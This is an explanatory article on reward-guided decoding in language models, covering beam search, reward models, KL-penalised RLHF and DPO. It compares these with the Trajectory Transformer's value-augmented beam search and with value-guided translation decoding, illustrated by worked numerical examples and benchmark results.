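# Reward-guided decoding in language models and its kinship with value-augmented beam search

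## Sequence models, decoding, and where an objective can sit

Reward-guided decoding methods steer a language model without changing it. The language model generates candidate continuations, a separate model scores them, and the scores help decide which one to output. Researchers have used these methods to make chatbot replies more helpful and less harmful, to improve summaries and, as a simple test case, to make answers longer.

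Reward-guided decoding is related to a planning method from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act so as to collect numerical rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer, a model that predicts sequences of states, actions and rewards. To plan with this model, the paper uses beam search, an old algorithm for generating text, with predicted reward in place of probability. Both methods rely on a model that predicts a sequence one item at a time.

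### From probabilities to text

A language model operates on tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its fixed vocabulary. Its input is a prefix: the prompt plus whatever part of the response already exists. For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a number, called a logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total gives the probability that each token comes next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these next-token probabilities:

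π_ref(y | x) = π_ref(y₁ | x) × π_ref(y₂ | x, y₁) × π_ref(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The symbol π_ref stands for the base model, meaning the frozen language model whose outputs a method steers. (Elsewhere in the field "base model" often means a model fresh from its first training on raw text. In the decoding literature it may well have had further training.)

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text by picking a token, appending it to the prefix and repeating until an end-of-sequence token comes up. Suppose the prompt is "The soup was" and the model gives "not" probability 0.5, "too" 0.4 and "cold" 0.1. Sampling draws one of the three at random with those probabilities. Dividing the logits by a "temperature" below 1 before the draw shifts probability toward the most probable token. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. Greedy decoding takes the most probable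 token at every step, which here is "not".

Greedy choice can go wrong because a good first token may lead nowhere in particular. Beam search hedges against this by carrying several prefixes forward at once. At each step the algorithm forms every one-token extension of every prefix it holds, scores each by its total log-probability, and keeps the B best, where B is the beam width. With B = 2, the soup example keeps "not" and "too" after one step and discards "cold". Now let "not" continue with "bad" (0.40), "hot" (0.35) or "good" (0.25), and "too" with "salty" (0.90) or "hot" (0.10):

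| Partial response | Probability | Log-probability | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| too salty | 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.360 | −1.02 | yes |
| not bad | 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.200 | −1.61 | yes |
| not hot | 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 | −1.74 | no |
| not good | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | −2.08 | no |
| too hot | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.040 | −3.22 | no |

If generation stops here, beam search returns "too salty", while greedy decoding would have returned the less probable "not bad". Discarding "cold" did no harm because no continuation of it could have a probability above 0.1. But beam search is a heuristic that never returns to a discarded prefix, so it can miss the most probable response. This would happen if the three openings had probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, with the third followed by one certain token and the other two each split evenly between two tokens. Beam search would discard the third opening, even though it leads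 to a response with probability 0.30 and the others lead to responses with probabilities of at most 0.18.

The procedure doesn't measure quality, and the most probable text is often poor. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generation algorithms, cites translation experiments in which wide beams made the output worse by favouring short sentences, and one in which an exact search for the most probable translation often returned the empty string. Its analogy is a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but a typical sequence is a near-even mix of heads and tails. Narrow beams still work well for tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output, but practitioners have increasingly turned to sampling for open-ended text.

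### Learning a score from preferences

Steering decoding by something other than probability requires another score, but nobody can write down a scoring rule for most of what people want from a piece of writing. The usual solution is to learn the rule from comparisons. People mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and a reward model learns to score the preferred response higher. The reward model is typically a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and response y.

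Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the common form of this training, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. It takes the probability that a person prefers one response to another to be σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

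loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. Because the loss depends only on the gap, adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 3 on one prompt need not mean the same as a 3 on another.

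The score is also only a proxy for what people want. A network infers it from a finite set of human judgements, and it may not match people's preferences in cases those judgements didn't cover. The reward model is also trained on comparisons of finished responses, so rating a partial response calls for a value function, which scores a prefix by the reward expected once the base model has completed it.

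### Training against the score

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which changes the language model's weights. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives rough sizes for the datasets behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's precursor to ChatGPT: about 10,000 examples to teach the question-and-answer format, comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The optimiser usually treats a whole response as one action with one reward at the end.

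Left to run freely, the optimiser will move towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. The standard brake is a penalty on KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence), a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a fine-tuned model π and the base model it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over responses y of π(y | x) × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, yes and no. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives yes 0.9 and no 0.1. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the trained model from the base model is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. It would be 0 if training changed nothing and 0.693 if the trained model always answered yes. The divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.511. If the trained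 model gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the base model, the divergence is infinite.

RLHF then searches for the weights that maximise

λ × (average reward) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where λ, the guidance strength, sets how much a unit of reward is worth in units of drift. Papers disagree about the letter. Rafailov and colleagues put a coefficient β in front of the penalty, which makes λ equal to 1/β, while Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, divide the penalty by β, so that their β is λ.

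In the yes-or-no case, suppose yes has a reward of 1, no has a reward of 0, and λ = 1. The unchanged model scores 0.5 on the objective. Answering yes 90% of the time scores 0.9 − 0.368 = 0.532, where 0.368 is the penalty for drift. Always answering yes scores only 0.307, because the added drift outweighs the added reward. The best policy answers yes about 73% of the time and scores 0.620. With λ = 3, the best policy answers yes about 95% of the time. The best policy is the tilted distribution, which is the base model's distribution reweighted by exp(λ × reward) and renormalised.

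Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and without a constraint the language model can end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers. Both reasons still apply, and *GVPO++* (2026) still presents the penalised objective as common practice, but the penalty is no longer universal. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) contrasts GRPO, a popular training algorithm that typically includes an explicit penalty, with DAPO, a variant that removes it. The Olmo 3 models examined in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) went through reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, using verifiable rewards from tasks where a program can check the answer. Such a checker is presumably less likely than a learned reward model to misjudge unfamiliar text, which would weaken the case for the penalty.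 The penalised objective is best read as the reference point for the theory of steering, and only a partial description of how developers train models today.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, aims at the same penalised objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, with a loss that raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the base model.

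### Three places for a goal

RLHF and DPO both build the objective into the model's weights. After training, the language model generates text without a reward model and with no extra computation per token, because its own probabilities now favour the rewarded behaviour. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, call methods of this kind "generator improvement". They grant that such methods are efficient to run but object that they offer little room to configure the reward afterwards. A developer who wants a different balance between, say, helpfulness and caution has to train the model again.

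A goal can also go into the model's input. A system prompt, for example, is text placed before the conversation that might tell a chatbot to answer in the style of a pirate. The goal can also be given as a number. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on recorded behaviour in which each step was labelled with the sum of the rewards still to come. At run time, the operator enters a target return, the model generates an action of the kind that accompanied such returns in the data, and the program subtracts each reward received from the target before the next step. In a small demonstration, the training data consisted of random walks on a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal node. When conditioned on the highest return possible from each point, the model produced shortest paths.

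Changing such a goal requires no more than typing a new one, but this works only because training has already tied the input to the behaviour. On most tasks, Chen and colleagues found their model competitive with plain imitation of the best-chosen slice of high-return data. This suggests that the target return works largely by selecting behaviour already in the data. A system prompt similarly depends on earlier training in following instructions.

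The remaining option is to keep the goal in a separate scorer and use it while the output is being generated. The simplest version is best-of-n, which draws n complete responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. Finer-grained versions work at every token, adding λ times a score to the base model's log-probability for each candidate. If a scorer gives "too" a 1 and the other two openings of the soup sentence a 0, then with λ = 1 the probability of "too" rises from 0.40 to 0.64. With λ = 0, the model behaves exactly like the base model. Mudgal and colleagues call this an "inference-time add-on", where inference means running a trained model. The drawback is that the scorer has to run too, in some methods at every token.

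These placements overlap more than their labels suggest. A scorer is itself a trained network, so its goal also sits in weights, though separate ones. The same reward model can be used in training or during decoding. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists its main uses as guiding a fixed model at inference, building training data and supplying the reward for reinforcement learning. Welleck and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning and reweighting at decoding time can even pursue the same target distribution. A developer can also combine all three placements by using a fine-tuned chatbot with a system prompt and best-of-n. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), another survey, researchers have explored rewards most extensively at the training stage.

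Researchers who build separate scorers value their modularity. Mudgal and colleagues credit such methods with configurability at inference time, and Rashid and colleagues describe reward models as easy to compose and reusable, without any cost, to guide any base model. If they are right, an objective applied during decoding is more manageable than one trained into the model's weights. But being manageable involves two distinct properties. A goal is swappable if people can replace it, reweight it, combine it with others or move it to another base model without retraining the base model. It is inspectable if people can locate it, understand it and show that it accounts for what the system does. Does placing the goal in a separate scorer make it easier to swap, or easier to inspect, than training it into the weights? The answers may differ, since an engineer can exchange one scorer for another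 without knowing what either has learned to reward.

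## How the Trajectory Transformer plans with value-augmented beam search

Janner and colleagues designed the Trajectory Transformer for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a task, such as making a simulated robot run, from a fixed set of recordings, without trying actions itself. The recordings may come from a mediocre controller, so the system has to outperform that controller while avoiding situations the recordings don't cover.

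Methods for this problem usually train one network to choose actions and another to estimate how good those actions are, and may train a third to predict how the world will respond. Janner and colleagues replaced these networks with a search procedure and a single Transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

### Turning behaviour into tokens

A trajectory is a recording of behaviour as a series of time steps, each with a state, an action and a reward. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the state is 17 numbers describing the positions and speeds of the body's parts, and the action is 6 numbers setting the forces at its joints. A language-model architecture needs a finite vocabulary, so Janner and colleagues divided the range of each number into 100 bins and used the bins as tokens. Each HalfCheetah time step becomes 17 state tokens, 6 action tokens and a reward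 token, and a trajectory becomes a sequence of these groups.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* tests two ways of placing the bins. Uniform bins all have the same width, which preserves distances, but a few extreme values can stretch the range and leave many bins empty. Quantile bins each hold the same share of the data, so they are narrower where the data is denser.

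As in a language model, the network learns to give a high probability to each token in the recordings, given the tokens before it. Because states, actions and rewards are all in one string, the same network learns how the recorded controller tends to act, what happens next and how much reward follows. The network is small, with four layers, and training took 6 to 12 hours on one graphics processor.

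Planning depends on accurate predictions many steps ahead, where small errors accumulate. On a simulated humanoid, Janner and colleagues compared their model with a set of conventional networks that predict one step at a time. They couldn't get the conventional networks to predict accurately for more than a few dozen steps, whereas the Transformer's predictions still looked like real movement after 100. They credited this mainly to the architecture and to predicting each part of a state in turn, because a version of the Transformer that could look back only one time step did about as well. Looking further back mattered more when the researchers hid each state reading with 50% probability.

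### Why the planner needs reward-to-go

Ordinary beam search on this model finds probable trajectories, which is enough for imitation. With this search, a model trained on recordings of expert controllers scored 104% and 109% of the benchmark's expert level on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d. To improve on a mediocre controller, the search has to rank plans by predicted reward. But if it counts only the reward collected so far, it will discard plans whose rewards come late.

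Suppose the beam has width 1, so the search can keep only one partial plan. Action X gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while action Y gives nothing now and a reward of 3 later.

| First action | Reward now | Reward later | Score by reward so far | Score with future reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Ranking by reward so far favors X and drops Y before its payoff arrives, while ranking by total reward favors Y. A beam of width 2 would also keep Y here, since it keeps both actions. But a wider beam doesn't help when the payoff comes after the plan ends. The paper's default plans cover 15 transitions (full time steps), so a reward at step 20 can affect the choice only through an estimate of what comes after the plan.

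Janner and colleagues supplied this estimate with reward-to-go, the discounted sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the trajectory:

R_t = r_t + γ × r_(t+1) + γ² × r_(t+2) + …

r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor that makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and Y's reward of 3 arrives one step later, Y's reward-to-go is 2.97. R_t already includes the current reward, so a total that counts each reward once is R_t plus the rewards from the steps before t.

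Reward-to-go is easy to compute for a recorded trajectory because the later rewards are known. Janner and colleagues calculated it for every step, sorted the values into bins and added each one to the sequence as a token after the reward. This brings each HalfCheetah time step to 25 tokens, and the Transformer learns to predict reward-to-go along with the other tokens.

The estimate is limited because it describes the controller that produced the data. Suppose that controller, after choosing Y, collected the 3 only one time in five. The average later reward after Y is then 0.6, which is less than X's immediate reward. With a beam of width 1 and an accurate estimate of that average, the search keeps X, even though a better controller could choose Y and collect the 3 every time. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that values for an improved controller would guide the search better. Learning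 such values takes dynamic programming, which computes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. They argue that the cruder estimate is often good enough because it only guides a search and doesn't choose actions by itself.

### Searching for a plan

Rewards appear only once per transition, so the planner can't use them to rank individual state or action tokens. It therefore searches at two levels, using probability to build each transition and reward to choose among sequences of transitions. With the paper's default settings, planning one action goes as follows:

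1. The planner gives the Transformer the current state and a few recent transitions, up to a context of five.
2. It extends each partial plan with candidate transitions, using beam search on probability. Action tokens come from the 20 most probable bins of the 100, and each part of the next state takes its single most probable bin.
3. It scores each extended plan by its cumulative predicted reward plus the predicted reward-to-go, and keeps the 256 best.
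4. It repeats the extension and scoring until the plans are 15 transitions long.
5. It carries out the first action of the best plan, observes the state that results and starts the search again.

Searching afresh after every action limits the damage from bad predictions, because the real state replaces the predicted one before the next decision.

The planner ranks candidates by predicted reward, but it considers only actions to which the model assigns fairly high probability, which are mostly actions like those in the recordings. A planner that could consider any action would tend to find ones whose reward the model overestimates. Janner and colleagues compare this problem to finding adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to fool a classifier. Restricting the candidates avoids much of the problem. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar purpose, but a large enough reward can outweigh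 the penalty for any finite amount of drift, whereas the planner never considers an action outside the candidate set, however high its reward.

The search takes a lot of computation. Choosing one action in HalfCheetah involves 256 plans of 15 transitions each, at 25 tokens per transition, or 96,000 tokens in total. Janner and colleagues report that choosing an action can take several seconds when the context is long, which is too slow for real-time control of most physical systems. They also report that in many environments a narrower beam and a shorter horizon save time without hurting performance. In his doctoral thesis, *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, Janner (2023) later described such sequence models as limited by the search algorithms used with them. His alternative was a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines all the steps of a plan together,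 so that generating a plan and optimising it become nearly the same operation.

### Results on simulated robots

Janner and colleagues tested the planner on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. Its locomotion tasks involve three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Each robot has three datasets: one of a half-trained controller's behaviour, one of the experience gathered while training that controller, and one that mixes half-trained and expert behaviour. Scores run from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert, and a controller can exceed 100. They trained five Transformers per dataset and ran each one three times.

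With quantile bins, the Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9 across the nine datasets. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading method that learns deliberately cautious value estimates, averaged 77.6, the Decision Transformer 74.7, and plain imitation 47.7. The 1.3-point lead over CQL is too small to mean much, because the paper's standard errors imply an uncertainty of about the same size in the Trajectory Transformer's average, assuming the errors on the nine datasets are independent. The Trajectory Transformer scored higher on six datasets and CQL on three. Janner and colleagues describe their method as on par with or better than earlier ones, but "on par" is the safer description for these tasks.

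The average fell to 72.6 with uniform bins, below the Decision Transformer. Nearly all of the drop came from one dataset, HalfCheetah's mixture of half-trained and expert behaviour, where quantile bins scored 95.0 and uniform bins 40.8. The velocities in that dataset cover such a wide range that uniform bins were too coarse to reproduce the expert's precise movements. Without it, the averages are 76.9 for quantile bins and 76.6 for uniform bins. The choice of bins therefore changed the overall average by more than the gap between the Trajectory Transformer and its closest rivals.

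### Guiding the search with a separate value function

The locomotion tasks give a reward at every step. AntMaze, another part of D4RL, is harder because a four-legged robot must cross a maze and receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. Few recordings contain any reward, so reward-to-go is too uninformative to guide the search.

For these mazes, Janner and colleagues replaced the Transformer's own estimate with a Q-function, a network that estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. They took it from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains its Q-function by dynamic programming. This lets value pass between recordings. If one recording runs from A to B and another from B to the goal, the reward at the goal raises the value of B, which in turn raises the value of heading from A to B. The Q-function can then favour a route that no single recording shows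 in full.

| Maze and dataset | Trajectory Transformer with Q-function | IQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umaze | 100.0 | 87.5 | 59.2 |
| Medium, play | 93.3 | 71.2 | 0.0 |
| Medium, diverse | 100.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Large, play | 66.7 | 39.6 | 0.0 |
| Large, diverse | 60.0 | 47.5 | 0.0 |
| Average | 84.0 | 63.2 | 11.8 |

The planner's scores are success rates over 15 runs, so 66.7 means ten successes and 60.0 means nine. With so few runs, the individual large-maze results have standard errors of more than 12 points, but the average lead of 21 points over IQL is well outside the planner's margin of error.

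IQL is the most informative comparison because its Q-function guides the beam search. IQL normally uses the Q-function for policy extraction, training another network to choose actions with high Q-values. Janner and colleagues conclude that planning with a Q-function as a search heuristic can be less susceptible to the Q-function's errors than policy extraction.

Suppose the robot stands at a junction where the right-hand path leads to the goal, but the Q-function mistakenly rates left at 0.6 and right at 0.5. A policy that follows these ratings turns left. The planner instead predicts 15 transitions along each path and then applies the Q-function again. If the new ratings are 0.4 on the left and 0.7 on the right, the planner turns right despite the initial mistake. This works only if the later ratings are more accurate than the first ones, or at least don't repeat the same mistake. A Q-function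 that overrates the whole left side of the maze would mislead both methods.

The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Janner and colleagues took IQL's figures from its own paper, so the two columns don't compare two uses of the same trained network. They also didn't degrade the Q-function to see how quickly each method got worse. Policy extraction could also lose performance because the extra network fits the Q-function's ratings badly. The result does show that adding a sequence model and a search to a learned value function can produce much better behaviour than the method that the value function came from.

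### Searching for a return or asking for one

The Decision Transformer does no search, because the operator enters the desired return as an input. It needs far less computation, since it produces one action instead of hundreds of candidate plans. It also relies on the data containing the behaviour the operator asks for. The datasets for the larger mazes lack complete demonstrations, so the model has no successful examples to associate with a high return, and it scored 0 on all four datasets.

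The gap of 84.0 to 11.8 is nevertheless a poor measure of how search compares with conditioning on a return, because the planner used a Q-function and the Decision Transformer did not. The published results include no maze scores for the planner with its own reward-to-go. The locomotion tasks offer a fairer comparison because both models learned only from recorded returns. There the planner's average was four points above the Decision Transformer's with quantile bins and two points below it with uniform bins. On this evidence, search alone brought at most a modest gain, and much of the improvement on the mazes probably came from better value estimates.

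### Earlier versions in translation

Janner and colleagues presented beam search as a tool borrowed from language processing, and researchers there had already combined it with value estimates. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017), in *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, changed the score that a decoder gives to each candidate token:

score = log-probability of the token + λ × Q(prefix including the token)

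Q is a value function in this formula too. The network was trained to predict the final score of a complete sequence from each of its prefixes. That score could be any property of the finished text, including its length.

Controlling the length of a reply shows why looking ahead helps. Li and colleagues made a dialogue model write replies of a fixed length. Ordinary beam search favoured the openings of short replies and then had to fill the remaining space, so a 20-word answer to an invitation to leave ended in "go" repeated over and over. With a network that predicted how many words were left, the decoder could choose openings suited to a long reply. The BLEU score, which measures the overlap of words and phrases with a human-written reference on a 100-point scale, rose only slightly, from 1.45 to 1.64. Raising λ from 1 to 5 made the replies less coherent, because the decoder departed further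 from the language model.

Li and colleagues preferred this to reinforcement learning partly because changing λ doesn't require a new model and partly because reinforcement learning can be unstable.

Later that year, He, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Decoding with Value Networks for Neural Machine Translation*, applied the idea to beam search for translation. Their value network takes the source sentence, the translation so far and a candidate word, and predicts the BLEU score the translation will get if the translation model completes it. The decoder combines this prediction with the word's probability. The researchers cited AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as their inspiration and reported significant improvements on several translation tasks.

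In the peer reviews that NeurIPS (2017) published with the paper, the reviewers disagreed about how strong the evidence was. One found the baselines well chosen and the result significant. Another noted that the system scored about 15 BLEU on English to German and 30 on English to French, while the best systems in a public competition had reached about 20 and 35, and questioned whether the gains would hold on a stronger system. The same reviewer noticed that in one of the paper's graphs, translation improved as the value network's weight fell. A third asked why the network predicted the average score of the possible completions rather than the best score. The same question applies to the recorded controller that follows Y with the right action only one time in five, because an average over ordinary continuations can undervalue an opening that a good search would exploit.

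### When value guidance helped translation

Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search*, ran a broader test. They compared several decoding methods on English to German and English to French, allowing up to 50 model evaluations per token of output. One was He and colleagues' method, which they called value-guided beam search. It ranks a prefix by

(1 − w) × (log-probability ÷ length) + w × value

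where w is the weight on the value. Another was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations further ahead before it commits to each token. They also tested best-of-n.

The outcome depended on what the value network had to predict. BLEU compares a translation with a human reference, which isn't available when a system translates a new sentence. Value guidance brought almost no improvement in BLEU. Value-guided beam search scored 27.17 on English to German, compared with 27.75 for ordinary beam search, and 39.33 on English to French, compared with 39.24.

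Leblond and colleagues then looked for the source of the difficulty by giving the value network different inputs and measuring its average error in predicting BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the source sentence and an unfinished translation, the error was 0.112. Providing the finished translation barely reduced it, to 0.111. Providing the human reference alongside the unfinished translation cut the error to 0.065, and providing both the reference and the finished translation cut it to 0.002. The difficulty therefore came less from predicting how a translation would end than from scoring it without the reference, which required the network to work out a good translation itself.

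They also used a score that needs no reference. Multilingual BERTScore measures how closely the words of a translation match the words of the source sentence, using a network trained on many languages. Here value guidance clearly worked:

| Method | English to German | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 83.40 | 84.48 |
| Value-guided beam search | 85.10 | 85.80 |
| Tree search with a value network | 84.97 | 86.31 |
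| Best-of-n with the score itself | 85.11 | 86.12 |

The best weight on the value was 0.5 for the reference-based scores and 0.9 or more for this score. Leblond and colleagues took the higher weight as a sign that the value estimates were better. The paper's formula puts the weight on the likelihood, although its description of tuning refers to it as the weight on the value.

A higher Multilingual BERTScore doesn't necessarily mean a better translation. The model's own output scored higher than the human references, and Leblond and colleagues observed that the metric favors word-for-word translations, which become less natural when a decoder optimizes the score with a large budget. But when they used tree search to raise this score with their original English-to-French model, BLEU also improved, reaching 40.31, about a point above beam search.

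Best-of-n is a simpler method that scores only finished translations, yet it matched value-guided beam search on English to German and beat it on English to French. As computation increased from 50 to 300 evaluations per token on English to French, best-of-n rose from 86.12 to 86.90, while value-guided beam search stayed at about 85.8. Best-of-n has the advantage of using the actual score of each finished translation, whereas value-guided beam search relies on a network's prediction of that score.

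## What carries over from planning to text, and what does not

The Trajectory Transformer and the value-guided translators look like one algorithm applied to two kinds of sequence. The correspondence runs as follows:

| Planning with the Trajectory Transformer | Reward-guided decoding | What changes in text |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Response | Every item is the decoder's own choice |
| State | Prefix | The decoder knows the next prefix exactly |
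| Action | Token or block of tokens | One token is a full step, with no result to wait for |
| Reward-to-go | Value function | It usually comes from a separate network and carries more of the load |
| Beam of plans | Candidate set | Candidates are often random draws, and sometimes only one survives |
| Recorded behaviour | Base model | The base model can produce new examples on demand |

### A world with nothing to predict

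In robot planning, an action is separate from its result, and the Trajectory Transformer has to predict the result. In a single reply from a language model, the chosen token determines the result, so choosing "too" after "The soup was" always gives "The soup was too". *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the usual formal version, in which the state is the prefix and the action is the next token.

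Janner and colleagues had to take great care with long-range prediction. Text decoding avoids this difficulty because a decoder that looks 100 tokens ahead has the exact words of the continuation, though its estimate of how good the continuation is can still be wrong.

Certainty about the next state also simplifies the value function. A planner's Q-function takes a state and an action, because the same action might lead to different places. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, point out that in text the value of adding a token is just the value of the longer prefix:

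Q(prefix, token) = V(prefix + token)

They can therefore train a network that scores prefixes, instead of learning a separate estimate for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. Comparing tokens at run time then requires scoring every extended prefix. Han and colleagues score only the base model's k most probable tokens and give all the others the average value of those k.

Replanning after each action has little point within a single reply, because the predicted state and the real one are identical and a fresh search has no new observation to work from. A chatbot normally can't take back text it has streamed to the reader, just as a robot can't take back a step. Before the text is streamed, though, mistakes are easier to undo than a robot's, because beam search can drop a prefix and best-of-n can discard whole responses.

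### More weight on the value estimate

HalfCheetah gives a reward at every step, so the score of a 15-step plan includes 15 predicted rewards as well as an estimate of later rewards. Mudgal and colleagues define the reward in text as zero for every token except the last. Until the response ends, the ranking therefore depends only on the estimate.

That makes the AntMaze tasks, with their single reward at the goal, a better comparison for text than the running robots. Text still provides more information than the mazes did, because a reward model can grade any finished response, including a mediocre one. Developers can also generate more responses from the base model when they need them, while an offline planner is limited to its recorded data.

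The source of the estimate differs too. The Trajectory Transformer learns behaviour and rewards in one network, so giving it a new goal would mean relabelling the recordings and training again. Language methods usually keep the scorer separate from the language model. Han and colleagues needed only the base model's output probabilities, so they could steer GPT-3.5 without access to its weights.

There are exceptions on both sides. The AntMaze planner's borrowed Q-function was a separate scorer too. In the other direction, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that a language model trained with DPO doubles as a value estimate. For a model that has reached the optimum of the penalised objective,

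log π(token | prefix) − log π_ref(token | prefix) = λ × [reward + V(prefix + token) − V(prefix)]

Here V is the value under the best policy for that objective, which differs from the value under the base model. Under this formula, training raises the probability of a token when the token improves the response's prospects. Ordinary beam search on such a model therefore acts as a reward-guided search without the separate scorer that is common in language work, and the paper reports that it improved on the DPO model's normal output.

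### Proposing, ranking and sampling

The Trajectory Transformer's planner proposes candidates by probability and ranks them by reward, while many language methods add the two together, which can produce different results. Suppose the base model gives token A a probability of 0.60 and token B 0.05, while the value function gives A 0.2 and B 0.9.

If both tokens make it into the candidate set, ranking by value picks B, even though the base model assigns it one-twelfth the probability of A. Adding log-probability to value weighted by λ = 1 gives A a score of −0.31 and B a score of −2.10, so A wins. With λ = 5, the scores are 0.49 and 1.50, so B wins. The operator can therefore adjust λ to control how much value counts relative to log-probability. The propose-and-rank version excludes any token that misses the candidate set, however high its value.

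Blockwise controlled decoding is probably the closest relative in text of the Trajectory Transformer's planner. Both use a model to propose candidates and value estimates to choose among them. Blockwise controlled decoding samples several blocks of tokens from the base model, keeps the one the value function scores highest, and repeats from there. It carries forward only one prefix, while the planner keeps 256 plans.

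The planner also always takes the plan with the highest score. The tokenwise methods of Mudgal and colleagues and of Han and colleagues instead sample the next token with probabilities proportional to π_ref × exp(λ × value). If A and B were the only candidates, λ = 5 would give B about 73% of the draws. Sampling suits an objective that penalises drift from the base model, because the optimum of that objective is a distribution over responses. It also reduces the effect of errors in the values, since a small error shifts the odds only slightly, whereas in a maximising search it can reverse a close decision.

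### When the environment answers back

So far, only the language model has added text after the prompt. In a conversation, the state after the model's turn also includes the user's next message. For an agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a search engine), the next state includes what the tool returns, such as a web page or an error message, and the agent has to wait for it.

*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) observes that the next state is still fixed when a model calls a tool that adds no randomness, such as a calculator. A search engine could also return the same page every time, but the agent wouldn't know in advance what was on it, so for planning purposes the page might as well be random. Rewards can also arrive before the end of a task. *ArCHer* (2024), which covers training for multi-turn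 agents, describes tasks in which the environment gives a reward after each utterance. Unpredictable results and intermediate rewards make these tasks more like robot planning than writing a single reply is.

Conversations with several turns also bring back a problem that a single reply doesn't have, because the reward depends partly on how the user responds. Suppose a support chatbot can offer a standard fix, which always earns a reward of 0.6, or ask the customer for an error log. Half of all customers can supply the log, which leads to a reward of 1. The rest give up, and the reward is 0. Asking earns 0.5 on average, so the chatbot should offer the fix.

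A search over whole conversations will contain a branch where the customer supplies the log. That branch has a predicted reward of 1, and a search that ranks branches by reward puts it first. In effect it has chosen the customer's reply along with its own words. The table compares this with two other ways of scoring the question, and adds a version in which 90% of customers can help:

| Score for asking | If 50% can help | Choice | If 90% can help | Choice |
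|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | 1 | Ask | 1 | Ask |
| Average reply | 0.5 | Fix | 0.9 | Ask |
| Worst reply | 0 | Fix | 0 | Fix |

Only the average gets both cases right. More computation makes the optimistic search worse because sampling more replies to the question raises the chance of at least one lucky outcome, from 50% with one reply to 94% with four.

But the same optimism is correct within a single reply, because the decoder controls the next step. Suppose the numbers are for two openings of one response, and the base model would continue the second well half the time and badly otherwise. A decoder that can compare continuations can keep the good one and collect the full reward of 1. The average of 0.5 is misleading here because it would lead the decoder to choose the worse opening. Being able to retry also gives a system control. An agent that can send four independent search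 queries, each with a 50% chance of success, and keep the best result has a 94% chance of success. A chatbot can't do the same with a customer, because it can't ask the same question four times independently and keep the best answer.

### Luck in games and traffic

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) argues that the Trajectory Transformer's beam search is too optimistic when outcomes depend on chance. In the paper's example, one action leads to +10 or −10 with equal probability, an average of 0, and another leads to 6 or 4, an average of 5. A beam search that ranks predicted trajectories by return finds the +10 and chooses the first action, despite its lower average.

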